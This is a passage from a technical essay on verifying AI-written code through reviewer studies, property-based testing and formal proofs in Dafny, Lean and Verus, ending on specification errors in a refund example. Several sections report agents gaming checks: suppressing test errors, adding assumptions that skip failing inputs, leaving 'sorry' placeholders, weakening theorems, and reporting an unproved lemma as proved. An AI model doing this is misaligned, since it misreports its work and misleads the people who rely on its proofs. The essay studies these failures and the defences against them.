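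Watanabe and colleagues counted every commit after the first, including any that the developer made before a reviewer had looked at the change, so these figures don't measure what reviewers caught. Claude co-authored later commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests. In the same projects, pull requests that people wrote themselves received further commits almost as often as the AI-assisted ones (41.5%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

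METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified would not be merged. It asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed those tests, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past and accepted only 68% of those, so METR adjusted its estimate to account for this. Some of the rejected AI-written changes had poor code quality, others broke something else, and others didn't solve the problem.

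These changes had passed tests of their behaviour, which is usually stronger evidence than passing a type checker. But the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Rejected pull requests are less informative. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read 654 of them for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* and found no stated reason for 67.9%. Reviewers rejected 1.5% of the 545 by agents for being too large and 1.1% for introducing bugs or breaking other code. The most common stated reason was that the project had chosen another solution.

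Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether a maintainer would merge current models' work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The instructions omit a lot, as ordinary requests do. A good solution has to reuse the project's existing code, follow its conventions and include tests that would catch real bugs. If the request mentions a bug that also exists in a related place, the agent should fix it in both places.

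Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* classes a criterion as blocking if failing it would make a maintainer refuse the change. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score on all the criteria. When Cognition published the benchmark in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

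A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the solutions pass every blocking criterion, because a solution can pass them all and still lose points on the rest. It isn't the share of changes that maintainers would merge. The best models lose about half the available points on work that maintainers would judge partly by unwritten requirements. A project can turn some of those requirements into types or lint rules, for example by giving prices a type that only `formatMoney` can display, but somebody first has to realise that the requirement exists.

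## Stating properties and testing them on generated inputs

A programmer can state the shop's third rule, that total refunds must not exceed the payment, as a property, and software can test it on hundreds of automatically generated inputs. A reviewer can then look for the fault by reading the test instead of the refund code. The test's usefulness depends on both the property and the inputs.

### From a property to a counterexample

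To write a property-based test, a programmer or an agent supplies a property and a generator, which produces inputs for the program. A library does the rest. The best known are QuickCheck, which introduced the technique for Haskell in 2000, and Hypothesis, for Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe such a test as an approximation of

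∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words, for every valid input x, the property P holds for x and the program's output f(x). There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test tries a sample.

This is a test of the original refund function in Python:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=100)))
def test_refunds_never_exceed_payment(amounts):
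    order = captured_order(paid=100)
    for amount in amounts:
        try:
            refund(order, amount)
        except ValueError:
            pass  # the shop refused this refund
    assert money_sent_to(order.customer) <= 100
```

The generator, on the line that starts with `@given`, produces lists of whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each list is a series of refund requests on one order. The last line is the property. `captured_order` creates an order for a new customer, and a stand-in for the bank records payments instead of making them.

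The test runs as follows:

1. Hypothesis generates a list, for example 37, 82, 5, 64.
2. The test requests those refunds. The faulty function accepts all four, because none is more than 100, and the shop pays out 188.
3. The property fails, so the list is a counterexample. If the property had held, Hypothesis would have tried another list, up to 100 lists by default.
4. Hypothesis shrinks the counterexample, which means that it searches for a smaller input that still fails.

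A simple shrinker removes items and lowers numbers, keeping each change only if the test still fails. It can remove the 64 and the 5 because 37 and 82 already total more than 100. It can't remove either of the remaining numbers, but it can lower the 37 to 19. It stops at 19 and 82, which total 101, because lowering either number further would make the test pass. A programmer can see from this pair that each refund is acceptable alone and that the shop should have refused the second.

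According to *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (2026), QuickCheck lets the programmer supply a function that lists smaller candidates for a value. The library moves to the first candidate that still fails the test and repeats the search from there. If the function ignores a rule the generator followed, the shrunk input may be invalid and fail for an unrelated reason. Hypothesis avoids this by building shrinking into its generators.

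### How many runs a fault needs

A test that makes only one refund per order never exposes the fault. If the generator instead draws two refunds uniformly from 1 to 100, 5,050 of the 10,000 possible pairs total more than 100, so a random pair exposes the fault with probability 50.5%.

If each input exposes a fault with probability p, then n independent inputs expose it at least once with probability

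1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten pairs of refunds, the chance of catching the fault is 1 − 0.495¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Hypothesis doesn't always draw uniformly, so the real odds differ somewhat, but its default of 100 inputs is more than enough for this fault.

If only one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, a test with 100 generated inputs has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 inputs. Passing a test with 100 inputs is therefore strong evidence against common faults but almost none against rare ones.

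In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) made small deliberate changes, called mutations, to the code of 40 projects and counted how many the projects' tests detected. Of the mutations that property-based tests detected, 76% were detected within the first 20 inputs. This suggests that more inputs soon stop helping, but the figure leaves out mutations that the tests never detected.

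The probability p also depends on the generator. If the generator draws two refunds of 1 to 50 each, they can't total more than 100, so p is zero and a million runs would find nothing.

### Common forms of property

Most useful properties take one of a few forms:

| Form | Example for the shop | Would it expose the refund fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip: reversing an operation restores the original | Saving an order and loading it again gives the same order | No |
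| Invariant: a condition always holds | Refunds on an order never exceed the payment | Yes |
| Agreement with a simpler version | The shop accepts exactly the refunds that a running total allows | Yes |
| Related inputs with related outputs | Doubling the payment and every refund doesn't change which refunds the shop accepts | No |

All four properties are correct, but two of them also hold in the faulty program. The invariant is also too weak on its own, since a function that refused every refund would satisfy it. Requiring agreement with a running total rules out such a function.

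Round-trip tests suit code that stores or converts data. Kiro's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes AI-written code for saving and retrieving API keys, which programs use as passwords with each other. A round-trip test failed on its 75th input and exposed a mistake in how the code handled prototypes, from which JavaScript objects inherit built-in properties. If one input in 75 triggered this fault, a test with 100 inputs would miss it about a quarter of the time.

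Metamorphic properties, which relate the outputs for different inputs, are useful when nobody knows the right answer. A tester can check that sin(π − x) equals sin(x) without knowing either value.

Agreement with another version is an especially convenient property to test when an agent rewrites an existing program, because the old program supplies the right answers. In *Ephyra*, Keles (2026) had agents write generators and compare Rust rewrites of well-known tools with the originals. The agents found 80 bugs across five systems, including 30 in a rewrite of the standard Unix commands, in about eight hours and for $330 in agent costs.

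### Anthropic's agent for Python packages

Programmers have been slow to adopt property-based testing, largely because good properties are hard to find. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code to find them. The agent reads a module's code and documentation, proposes properties that it finds evidence for, writes Hypothesis tests and runs them. It then checks whether each failure comes from the code or the test, and whether any passing test is trivial. In one run, a test had passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. When the agent removed the wrapper, the test failed and exposed a bug.

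The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, and it wrote 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50, sampled from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They found 56% valid, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and 32% both valid and worth sending to a package's maintainers. They then had the model score all the reports on a revised scale. Of the 21 reports with the top score, 18 were valid.

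The team reported five bugs to maintainers, who merged fixes for three. One was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, where a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, though the distribution has only positive values. Another was in a function that was meant to split a dictionary into chunks but returned the first chunk repeatedly. The agent had tested whether joining the chunks restored the dictionary. The third was a missing bracket in a colour code. The team had also submitted a fix for a fourth bug, which was still pending.

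The maintainers rejected the fifth report. The agent had tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. The function doesn't do so for the older Julian calendar, but the maintainers said this was intended, and only they could decide which property was right.

Checking the reports took a lot of work. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, the team's later account, says that three paid experts reviewed the most important ones, at an average of an hour per bug, and that the team then checked each one again. The team calls this more laborious than its normal reviews. But the hour per bug is one of the few measurements of human time in this field, and it shows that a failed property can also add to what people have to review.

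Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent design with newer models on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of those bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, fixed 23 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response.

### Properties from written requirements

Anthropic's agent tests only the properties it finds in the code and its documentation. This works well for an established library, but a coding agent that misunderstands a rule may put the same mistake in the code and the comments. If a comment above the refund function read "each refund must not exceed the payment", a test based on it would pass even though several refunds could together exceed the payment.

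Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, starts from written requirements instead. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* and *Does your code match your spec?* describe the steps:

1. The agent drafts requirements and the developer revises them. They follow a sentence pattern called EARS, such as "WHEN a customer requests a refund, THE System SHALL refuse it if total refunds would exceed the payment".
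2. Kiro selects the requirements that it can test and turns each into a property that begins with "for any". Here that could be "for any sequence of refund requests, the total refunded never exceeds the payment".
3. It writes a test for each property, including the generator, and links the test to the requirement.
4. It runs the test on generated inputs. If one fails, Kiro can correct the code itself or ask the developer whether the code, the requirement or the test is wrong.

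In Kiro's example, a traffic-light simulator must keep at most one direction green. The generator produces sequences of operations, such as light changes and emergency modes, and the test counts the green lights after each one. A reviewer can trace the requirement to this test, though the tests are optional by default. Kiro's documentation warns that a property that is too weak or wrong will pass while the program misbehaves.

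In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether starting from requirements changes what an agent finds. They had Claude Opus 5 agents write property-based tests for 25 applications that coding agents had built from requirements documents. One agent had to write down properties from the document before it could open the code, while the other saw only the code.

The two agents together found 169 apparent bugs. Both found 70 of them, the agent with the requirements found another 56, and the agent with only the code found another 43. The agent with the requirements wrote 566 tests and the other wrote 1,384. Their prompts also differed, so the requirements alone may not explain the gap in test numbers. An AI reviewer decided which failures were bugs, and people who checked 25 of its decisions agreed with all of them.

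The agent that worked from the requirements mostly found cases where the application didn't do what it was supposed to do. In a photo-sharing application, for example, following a public account should take effect immediately. The agent tested this for pairs of users with different histories and found a pair for which it failed. If a user had asked to follow a private account and the owner then made it public, the request stayed pending even when the user tried again. The agent that worked from the code more often found inputs that the code couldn't handle, such as a malformed quantity that crashed a shopping cart.

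Requirements also show which part to fix when two parts of a program conflict. In a chat application, the display code hid the "kick" button when two members had equal rank, but the removal code let one remove the other. Both agents found the conflict. The requirements allowed the removal, so the display code was wrong. The agent without the requirements proposed changing the removal code, which would have made its test pass but violated the requirements.

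### Property failures as feedback to the model

A failed property can also help a model correct its code before anyone reviews it. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two AI agents, a writer that produces the program and a tester that writes properties from the problem description. The tester discards any property that contradicts the examples in the problem. It then runs the program on 64 generated inputs and sends the writer the failing input with the fewest tokens, along with the property that was violated. The writer can revise the program up to five times.

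The researchers compared PGS with other ways of giving a model feedback, also limited to five revisions. These are the shares of problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved:

| Problems | No feedback | Best other method | PGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.2% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| MBPP | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| CodeContests | 42.1% | 49.9% | 55.9% |

On the two harder sets, most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and properties added three to six points. Scores on those sets varied by about two points between repeated runs, so the smaller gain is less certain. On SWE-bench, PGS solved 70.2% of tasks, compared with 65.5% for a standard agent.

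A separate experiment kept the failure the same and changed only its description. On the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before revision. This rose to 32.0% after the model saw the input with the expected and actual outputs, and to 36.2% when the feedback described the failure as a violated property. On easy problems, showing the shortest failing input raised the share solved by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 points for the longest.

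The researchers also inserted the property checks into programs without correcting the programs. Undetected wrong answers fell from 25.3% to 12.6% of outcomes. About half of the wrong answers therefore violated none of the properties, even though the contest problems were precisely described.

In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) varied whether the model that wrote the tests received the specification as a checklist of rules. With the checklist, the coding model produced correct programs 38 percentage points more often, on each of three Claude models. Doubling the budget without the checklist barely helped. The study used only 18 tasks, but the gap was consistent across them (p = 0.002).

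Properties work best alongside ordinary tests. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude write property-based tests and ordinary tests for 16 faulty programs. Each kind exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13. These experiments counted correct programs or detected faults, and none measured how long a person needed to review the result.

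### Reading the property and the generator

A reviewer who relies on the refund test has to read about ten lines plus the helper functions. Shukla and colleagues' agent keeps a list of its properties in plain language, so a reviewer can compare them with the requirements without reading code. The list shows what the agent meant to test, but even a good property finds no bugs if its generator produces unsuitable inputs.

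Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 faults in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to expose them with property-based tests based on the documentation. The best of nine models found 83%. Claude Opus 5 later found 88% in Shukla and colleagues' experiment. In a sample of the failures, 31% happened because the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the very inputs that triggered the fault, and another 31% because the generator's range was too narrow. An agent could ruin the refund test in the same way by adding one line:

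```python
assume(sum(amounts) <= 100)
```

This makes Hypothesis skip every list that totals more than 100, so the fault can no longer make the test fail, even though the condition looks like a sensible rule about valid refunds.

The reviewer also has to check where the expected answer comes from. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, examined 12 sets of property tests for an air traffic control simulator. Across 366 mutations of the code, the property tests caught only three that the ordinary tests had missed. One test checked the width of the loop that a waiting aircraft flies, and allowed an error of 6%. A mutation made the loop 24% narrower and the test still passed, because it calculated the expected width with the same faulty code. Taking the expected value from published flight procedures instead exposed eight more mutations. The evidence comes from one system, whose author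 also wrote the tests, but any agent that writes both code and tests could make the same mistake. In the refund test, the limit should be the number 100 rather than the result of a function the agent wrote.

An agent can state a rule correctly and still not write a useful test for it. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent wrote down what the code should do before it wrote tests. In 61.1% of attempts it described the rule that a known bug violated, but only 54.9% of those attempts led to a test that exposed the bug. Luu also found that agents choose weak properties.

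You can check a test without reading the program by breaking the program on purpose. If a tool removes the payment limit from the refund function and the test still passes, the test doesn't check that limit. Projects should also require a person to approve changes to the tests, because models often change a test instead of fixing the code, as Kiro's developers noted when they introduced property-based tests.

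Even when a sound test passes, some untested input may break the property, and only a proof for all inputs can rule that out. The program may also misbehave in ways that no property covers. The refund test counts only money sent to the right customer, so if the function paid somebody else, the total would be zero and the test would pass. The test also makes its requests one after another, so it can't show what happens when two arrive together. Shukla and colleagues found a fault of that kind in an application for storing code, which confirmed every change and then lost some of them. They found it only because their test had several users save changes at the same moment.

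## Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification goes further than type checking. Someone writes a precise specification, and the checker rejects the code until it has a proof that the code meets the specification for every input.

### Conditions in types and contracts

A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the shop could define a refund amount like this:

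```dafny
type RefundAmount = cents: int | cents > 0 witness 1
```

The type contains every whole number greater than zero. The `witness` is an example that shows the type isn't empty. The TypeScript version of `RefundAmount` checked the same rule while the program ran. Dafny rejects the program before it runs unless it can prove that every number the code uses as a `RefundAmount` is positive. If a number comes from a web form, the code has to check that it's positive first, and Dafny can then use that check in its proof.

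A dependent type can mention other values in the program. In Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, this type depends on how much the customer has paid and how much the shop has already refunded:

```lean
def RefundFor (paid refunded : Nat) : Type :=
  { amount : Nat // 0 < amount ∧ refunded + amount ≤ paid }
```

`Nat` means a whole number from zero up, and ∧ means "and". The type `RefundFor` expresses the shop's third rule. A value of type `RefundFor 100 60` is a number together with a proof that the number is positive and that adding it to 60 gives at most 100. Such a proof exists for 40 but not for 60, so no code can construct the second refund of 60 from the original example.

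A contract attaches the conditions to a function. Its preconditions must hold before a call, and the caller has to establish them. Its postconditions must hold afterwards, and the function has to establish those. Here is the refund function in Dafny with a contract and the agent's original mistake:

```dafny
class CapturedPayment {
  const paid: int
  var refunded: int

  method Refund(amount: int) returns (accepted: bool)
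    requires amount > 0 && 0 <= refunded <= paid
    modifies this
    ensures refunded <= paid
    ensures accepted == (old(refunded) + amount <= paid)
    ensures refunded == old(refunded) + (if accepted then amount else 0)
  {
    if amount > paid { return false; }
    refunded := refunded + amount;
    return true;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line lists the preconditions, and `old(refunded)` means the total refunded before the call. The first `ensures` line is the shop's third rule. The other two require the shop to accept exactly the refunds that fit and to add the right amount to the total.

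Dafny checks the method as follows:

1. It assumes the preconditions, so `amount` is positive and `refunded` is between 0 and `paid`.
2. It follows each path through the body. On the path that continues past the `if`, `amount` is at most `paid`.
3. On that path the new total is `refunded + amount`.
4. It tries to prove that `refunded + amount` is at most `paid`.

The last step fails because two numbers that are each at most `paid` can add up to more than `paid`, as the two refunds of 60 on a payment of 100 did. So Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition on the path that ends in `return true`. If the agent changes the comparison to `amount > paid - refunded`, then `amount` is at most `paid - refunded` on that path. Adding `refunded` to both sides gives the required result for every possible payment.

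The contract is about as long as the body, so a reviewer of this one method saves almost no reading. A reviewer saves more when the body is long, or when agents rewrite it often and the contract stays the same. Like the property-based test, the contract doesn't cover payments to the wrong customer or requests that arrive together.

### What a person reads in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny and Verus (a tool that adds contracts to Rust) turn the code and its contract into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The solver can handle simple code like the refund method by itself. It can't follow every possible number of repetitions of a loop, so someone has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after each pass.

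mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* (2026) contains a compact example that Claude wrote in SPARK, a version of the language Ada with contracts. The function computes powers by repeated squaring, and its invariant is

Result · B^E = Base^Exp

To compute 3⁵, the loop starts with Result = 1, B = 3 and E = 5. After one pass the values are 3, 9 and 2, and after another they are 3, 81 and 1. On the final pass Result becomes 243 and E becomes 0. Result × B^E equals 243 every time. Once E is 0, B^E is 1, so Result must be the answer.

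A person who relies on the verifier needs to read the preconditions, the postconditions and any definitions they mention, but can skip the body, the invariants and the other hints.

Lean keeps the program, the theorem about it and the proof separate:

```lean
def refund (paid refunded amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if refunded + amount ≤ paid then refunded + amount else refunded

theorem refund_within_payment (paid refunded amount : Nat)
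    (h : refunded ≤ paid) : refund paid refunded amount ≤ paid := by
  unfold refund
  split <;> omega
```

The function returns the new total. The theorem is that if earlier refunds don't exceed the payment, the new total doesn't either. The last two lines are the proof. They expand the function's definition, handle the two outcomes of the `if` separately and leave the arithmetic to an automatic procedure. A reviewer needs to read only the theorem.

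In Lean, a theorem is a type and its proof is a value of that type. A small program called the kernel checks that the two match, whether a person, a model or an automatic procedure produced the proof. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, argues for this design in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). A kernel of a few thousand lines is short enough to audit completely, and people have written independent versions to cross-check it.

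With Verus, people have to trust the solver's result, which nobody can check again outside Verus. De Moura adds that proofs that depend on a solver often break when the solver changes. But the solver finds much of the proof itself.

### The proposal that agents prove their work

*Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* starts from a reviewer's wish for a short summary that can replace reading a change. Names can mislead, comments can be wrong, and most type signatures are too vague, but a specification that a machine has checked against the code is both short and reliable. The essay therefore proposes that a person describe what they want and an agent write both the specification and the code. The person corrects the specification until it matches what they intended, and a prover rejects any code that doesn't meet it.

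The author tried this on the exponentiation function. Claude needed about an hour, most of it spent waiting for the prover, and more guidance than the author had expected. Its first attempt was over 130 lines long, and starting over reduced that to 50. The interface, which contains the contract, made up about a quarter of the code. In a review, the author would glance at the rest to make sure the agent hadn't cheated, then read only the interface.

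The function is tiny, and the author already knew the algorithm well. The last version shows how much care an interface can need. Claude generalised the function to work with any kind of multiplication, and the new interface included statements that SPARK accepts without proof, such as that the multiplication is associative. Floating-point multiplication isn't associative because of rounding, so if someone used the function with floating-point numbers, the proof could still pass even though this assumption was false.

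Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, published in December, that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, mainly by making it cheaper. By 2009, researchers had proved the operating system kernel seL4 correct. Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day per line of C. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. Language models can lower the cost of proof because a wrong attempt does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Kleppmann expects that people could then ignore AI-written code as they ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He accepts that somebody would still have to get the specification right.

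Keles replied in *Test, don't (just) verify*. He agrees that only a proof can show the absence of bugs, but he disputes that an engineer could describe a program in words and let AI do the rest. A model would have to translate the description into a formal specification, and no tool can check that translation, so it becomes part of the trusted base. *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock* leaves that check to the person, so its proposal works only if that person can read formal specifications.

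Keles also points out that a proof needs a mathematical model of its subject. Some subjects, such as how fast code runs on a modern processor, have no good model, and it is far easier to run the program and time it.

He also objects that when an agent fails to find a proof, it can't tell whether the theorem is false or merely hard, whereas a test can show that it is false with one counterexample. Rinard's experience supports this. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026), he describes how Claude Code sometimes got stuck on difficult or false theorems until he suggested changing the program so that an easier theorem would do. Running a property-based test before attempting a proof takes little effort and can prevent some of this.

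Finally, Keles argues that proof assistants, which include Lean, produce slow programs because they represent data in ways that suit proofs. This applies less to Verus, which checks ordinary Rust, and de Moura says that Lean programs already run about as fast as those written in Haskell or OCaml. Where speed is a problem, Keles recommends proving a simple version correct, writing a separate fast version and testing that the two agree on random inputs. These tests give evidence that the fast version is correct but do not prove it.

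### How well models prove code correct

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the programs met them. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%. Models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the error messages between attempts. The researchers attribute the low score in Lean mainly to training on mathematics instead of code. They inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

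Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested each part of the job separately on 1,006 programming contest problems in Rust and Verus. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, had one attempt at each task:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.2% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 13.8% |
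| Do all three from a description | 6.8% |

Within months, models could do nearly all of the proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the specifications of all 1,007 problems then in the collection. The tool translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. Cheaper models also did well. Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort proved all ten theorems in a sample for about $0.48 each.

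These agents could run Lean as often as they liked and submit each proof up to 40 times, so the result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The model may have seen some of those Verus proofs in training, since they had been public since May, but nobody had published Lean proofs of the 1,325 theorems.

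Proving is thus no longer the bottleneck for short programs that come with a good specification. Results are much weaker when a model has to write the specification too. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, do the whole job, including the specification, on 687 VeriContest problems, and it succeeded in 7.8% of attempts. Of the programs their system verified, 14.8% still failed hidden tests. In another of their experiments, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but almost 95% of those had no postcondition to prove, so an acceptance rate alone means little. Neither group tested Opus 5.5 on the whole job.

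Claude also produced a machine-checked Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August 2026. People at Anthropic wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. This is evidence about how much effort proving takes, but not about how to choose a theorem for a new program.

### The zlib proof and its trusted base

Early in 2026, agents converted zlib, a C library that a great many programs use to compress data, into Lean and proved theorems about the result. According to de Moura, they were ordinary Claude models with no special training in proofs and little human guidance. AI Engineer (2026) puts the work at about a week and 32,000 lines of proof. The main theorem, for any data and any compression level, is

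size(data) < 2³⁰ bytes ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Under the theorem, compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. The plain-language requirement had no size limit. De Moura explains that the AI chose a limit large enough to complete the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. A reader who skipped the theorem would not know about the limit.

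This theorem covers only data that the library has compressed itself. It doesn't prove that the library can read files from other programs, that it handles damaged or malicious files safely, or that compression makes anything smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests, which provides evidence on some of these points. The agents proved the same kind of theorem for two related formats.

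In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes then had a Claude agent attack the library. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code had proofs and be discouraged. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs.

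They found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but found two other faults. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. The reader didn't check the content size listed in an archive, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n has that value, the addition wraps around and gives 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites other memory. Attackers often exploit faults of this kind. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had it, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.

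The zlib theorem is still true, but it describes the functions as Lean defines them. To apply it to a running program, you also have to trust the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, which is encouraging, but they looked mainly for crashes and would have missed many wrong answers.

The theorem's statement is also part of the trusted base. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying cryptographic systems, explains that the kernel will accept a proof of a misstated theorem, even though that proof doesn't establish the intended property.

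### Larger programs that agents have verified

Agents have since proved much larger programs correct. Rinard's project, Axon, is a compiler for a small language inspired by Fortran. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. So far, agents have built and verified its back end. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small operating system, and *SafeJIT* (2026) covers an engine that translates programs into machine code while they run.

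| Program | Size | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | 38,188 lines of Lean, 81% of them theorems and proofs | 34 days |
| Solidus back end | Not stated | 1,700 hours of agent time, about $150,000 |
| xv6 | 1.6 million lines, mostly proofs | 102 days |
| SafeJIT | Proof about 75 times as long as the code | 29 days |

For comparison, seL4 needed 20 person-years and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The new figures are in calendar days or machine hours and leave out the time people spent supervising, so we can't calculate how much human time was saved. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* gives one of the few estimates of that saving. Its agents translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from another proof language into Lean with about two person-days of human work, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. People could define once what counts as a correct translation and apply that definition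 to every statement, which isn't possible when each function has to do something different.

Nobody timed a reviewer in these projects either, but Rinard records how much code was left to read. He didn't examine any of the verified code. The proof depends on about 200 lines that define the source language and 500 that model the processor. About 1,230 more lines, which read the source text and print the finished assembly code, have no proof. A careful reviewer would therefore have roughly 1,900 lines to check. Rinard only scanned them and found them broadly plausible.

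Those lines need careful reading. Axon used a processor register called x18, which programs must not use on Apple computers, and a test exposed the mistake. Rinard's model covers only the processor, not the operating system's rules, so he thinks a proof could easily have missed this. The model is also known to round certain floating-point results inaccurately. But the proof exposed a mistake that testing is likely to miss. In a rare case, the compiler generated no code for copying a number from memory to a register.

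*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a similar gap in security software that agents wrote in SPARK. An agent swapped two fields in the code that calculates encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. When the researchers tried the program with OpenSSH, the standard implementation, the first encrypted message failed.

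A large program may need only a small trusted specification. The proof for xv6 includes a specification for each of the kernel's functions, but readers don't have to trust most of them. If the specifications of two parts conflict, the proof of the theorem about the whole kernel fails. A reader can therefore concentrate on that theorem and the model of the hardware.

Agents can also undermine proofs, much as they silence type errors. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. When Rinard's agent struggled, it sometimes left a `sorry` in place and argued that this was acceptable. At other times it added assumptions to a theorem or weakened the conclusion. An agent working on SafeJIT reported a lemma as proved although its proof still contained a `sorry`.

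These tricks are easier to catch than a bad cast, because a project can automate the check. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the theorem is byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent received and Lean lists no assumptions beyond its three standard ones. They then recheck every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project. Agents must not be able to influence such checks. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote programs that check the answers of automatic solvers, and the agents' own tests passed several times even though the work was faulty. One checker had a complete proof but could still print the wrong verdict, because the proof didn't cover the code that produced the output.

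Large proofs can also take a long time to check. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents worked on existing C code from another compression library, and a single proof file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory to process. Whenever an agent changes the program, it may have to repair the proof and check it again before anyone can rely on the theorem.

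Paradigm also had to keep changing the theorem that served as Solidus's specification while the agents worked, because it wasn't clear until late what they could prove. No human read or wrote a line of Solidus, but people decided which changes to the specification were acceptable. When Paradigm left those decisions to the agents, the specification tended to drift from its purpose, or the agents exploited gaps in it. The finished theorem guarantees that a compiled program gives the same results as the original, but it doesn't limit the compiled program's size. On Paradigm's tests, the output is almost three times as large as the standard compiler's.

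## The difficulty of writing the specification

The refund method's contract is wrong, so a proof that the method meets it is of little use. Suppose a customer who paid 100 asks for a refund of 40. The shop pays it, but the reply gets lost on the network, so the customer's browser sends the request again. The shop then pays another 40 that nobody meant to ask for, bringing the total to 80. The Dafny contract requires this second payment, because it makes the shop accept any refund that keeps the total within the payment. If an agent wrote a method that numbered the requests and ignored repeats, Dafny would reject it.

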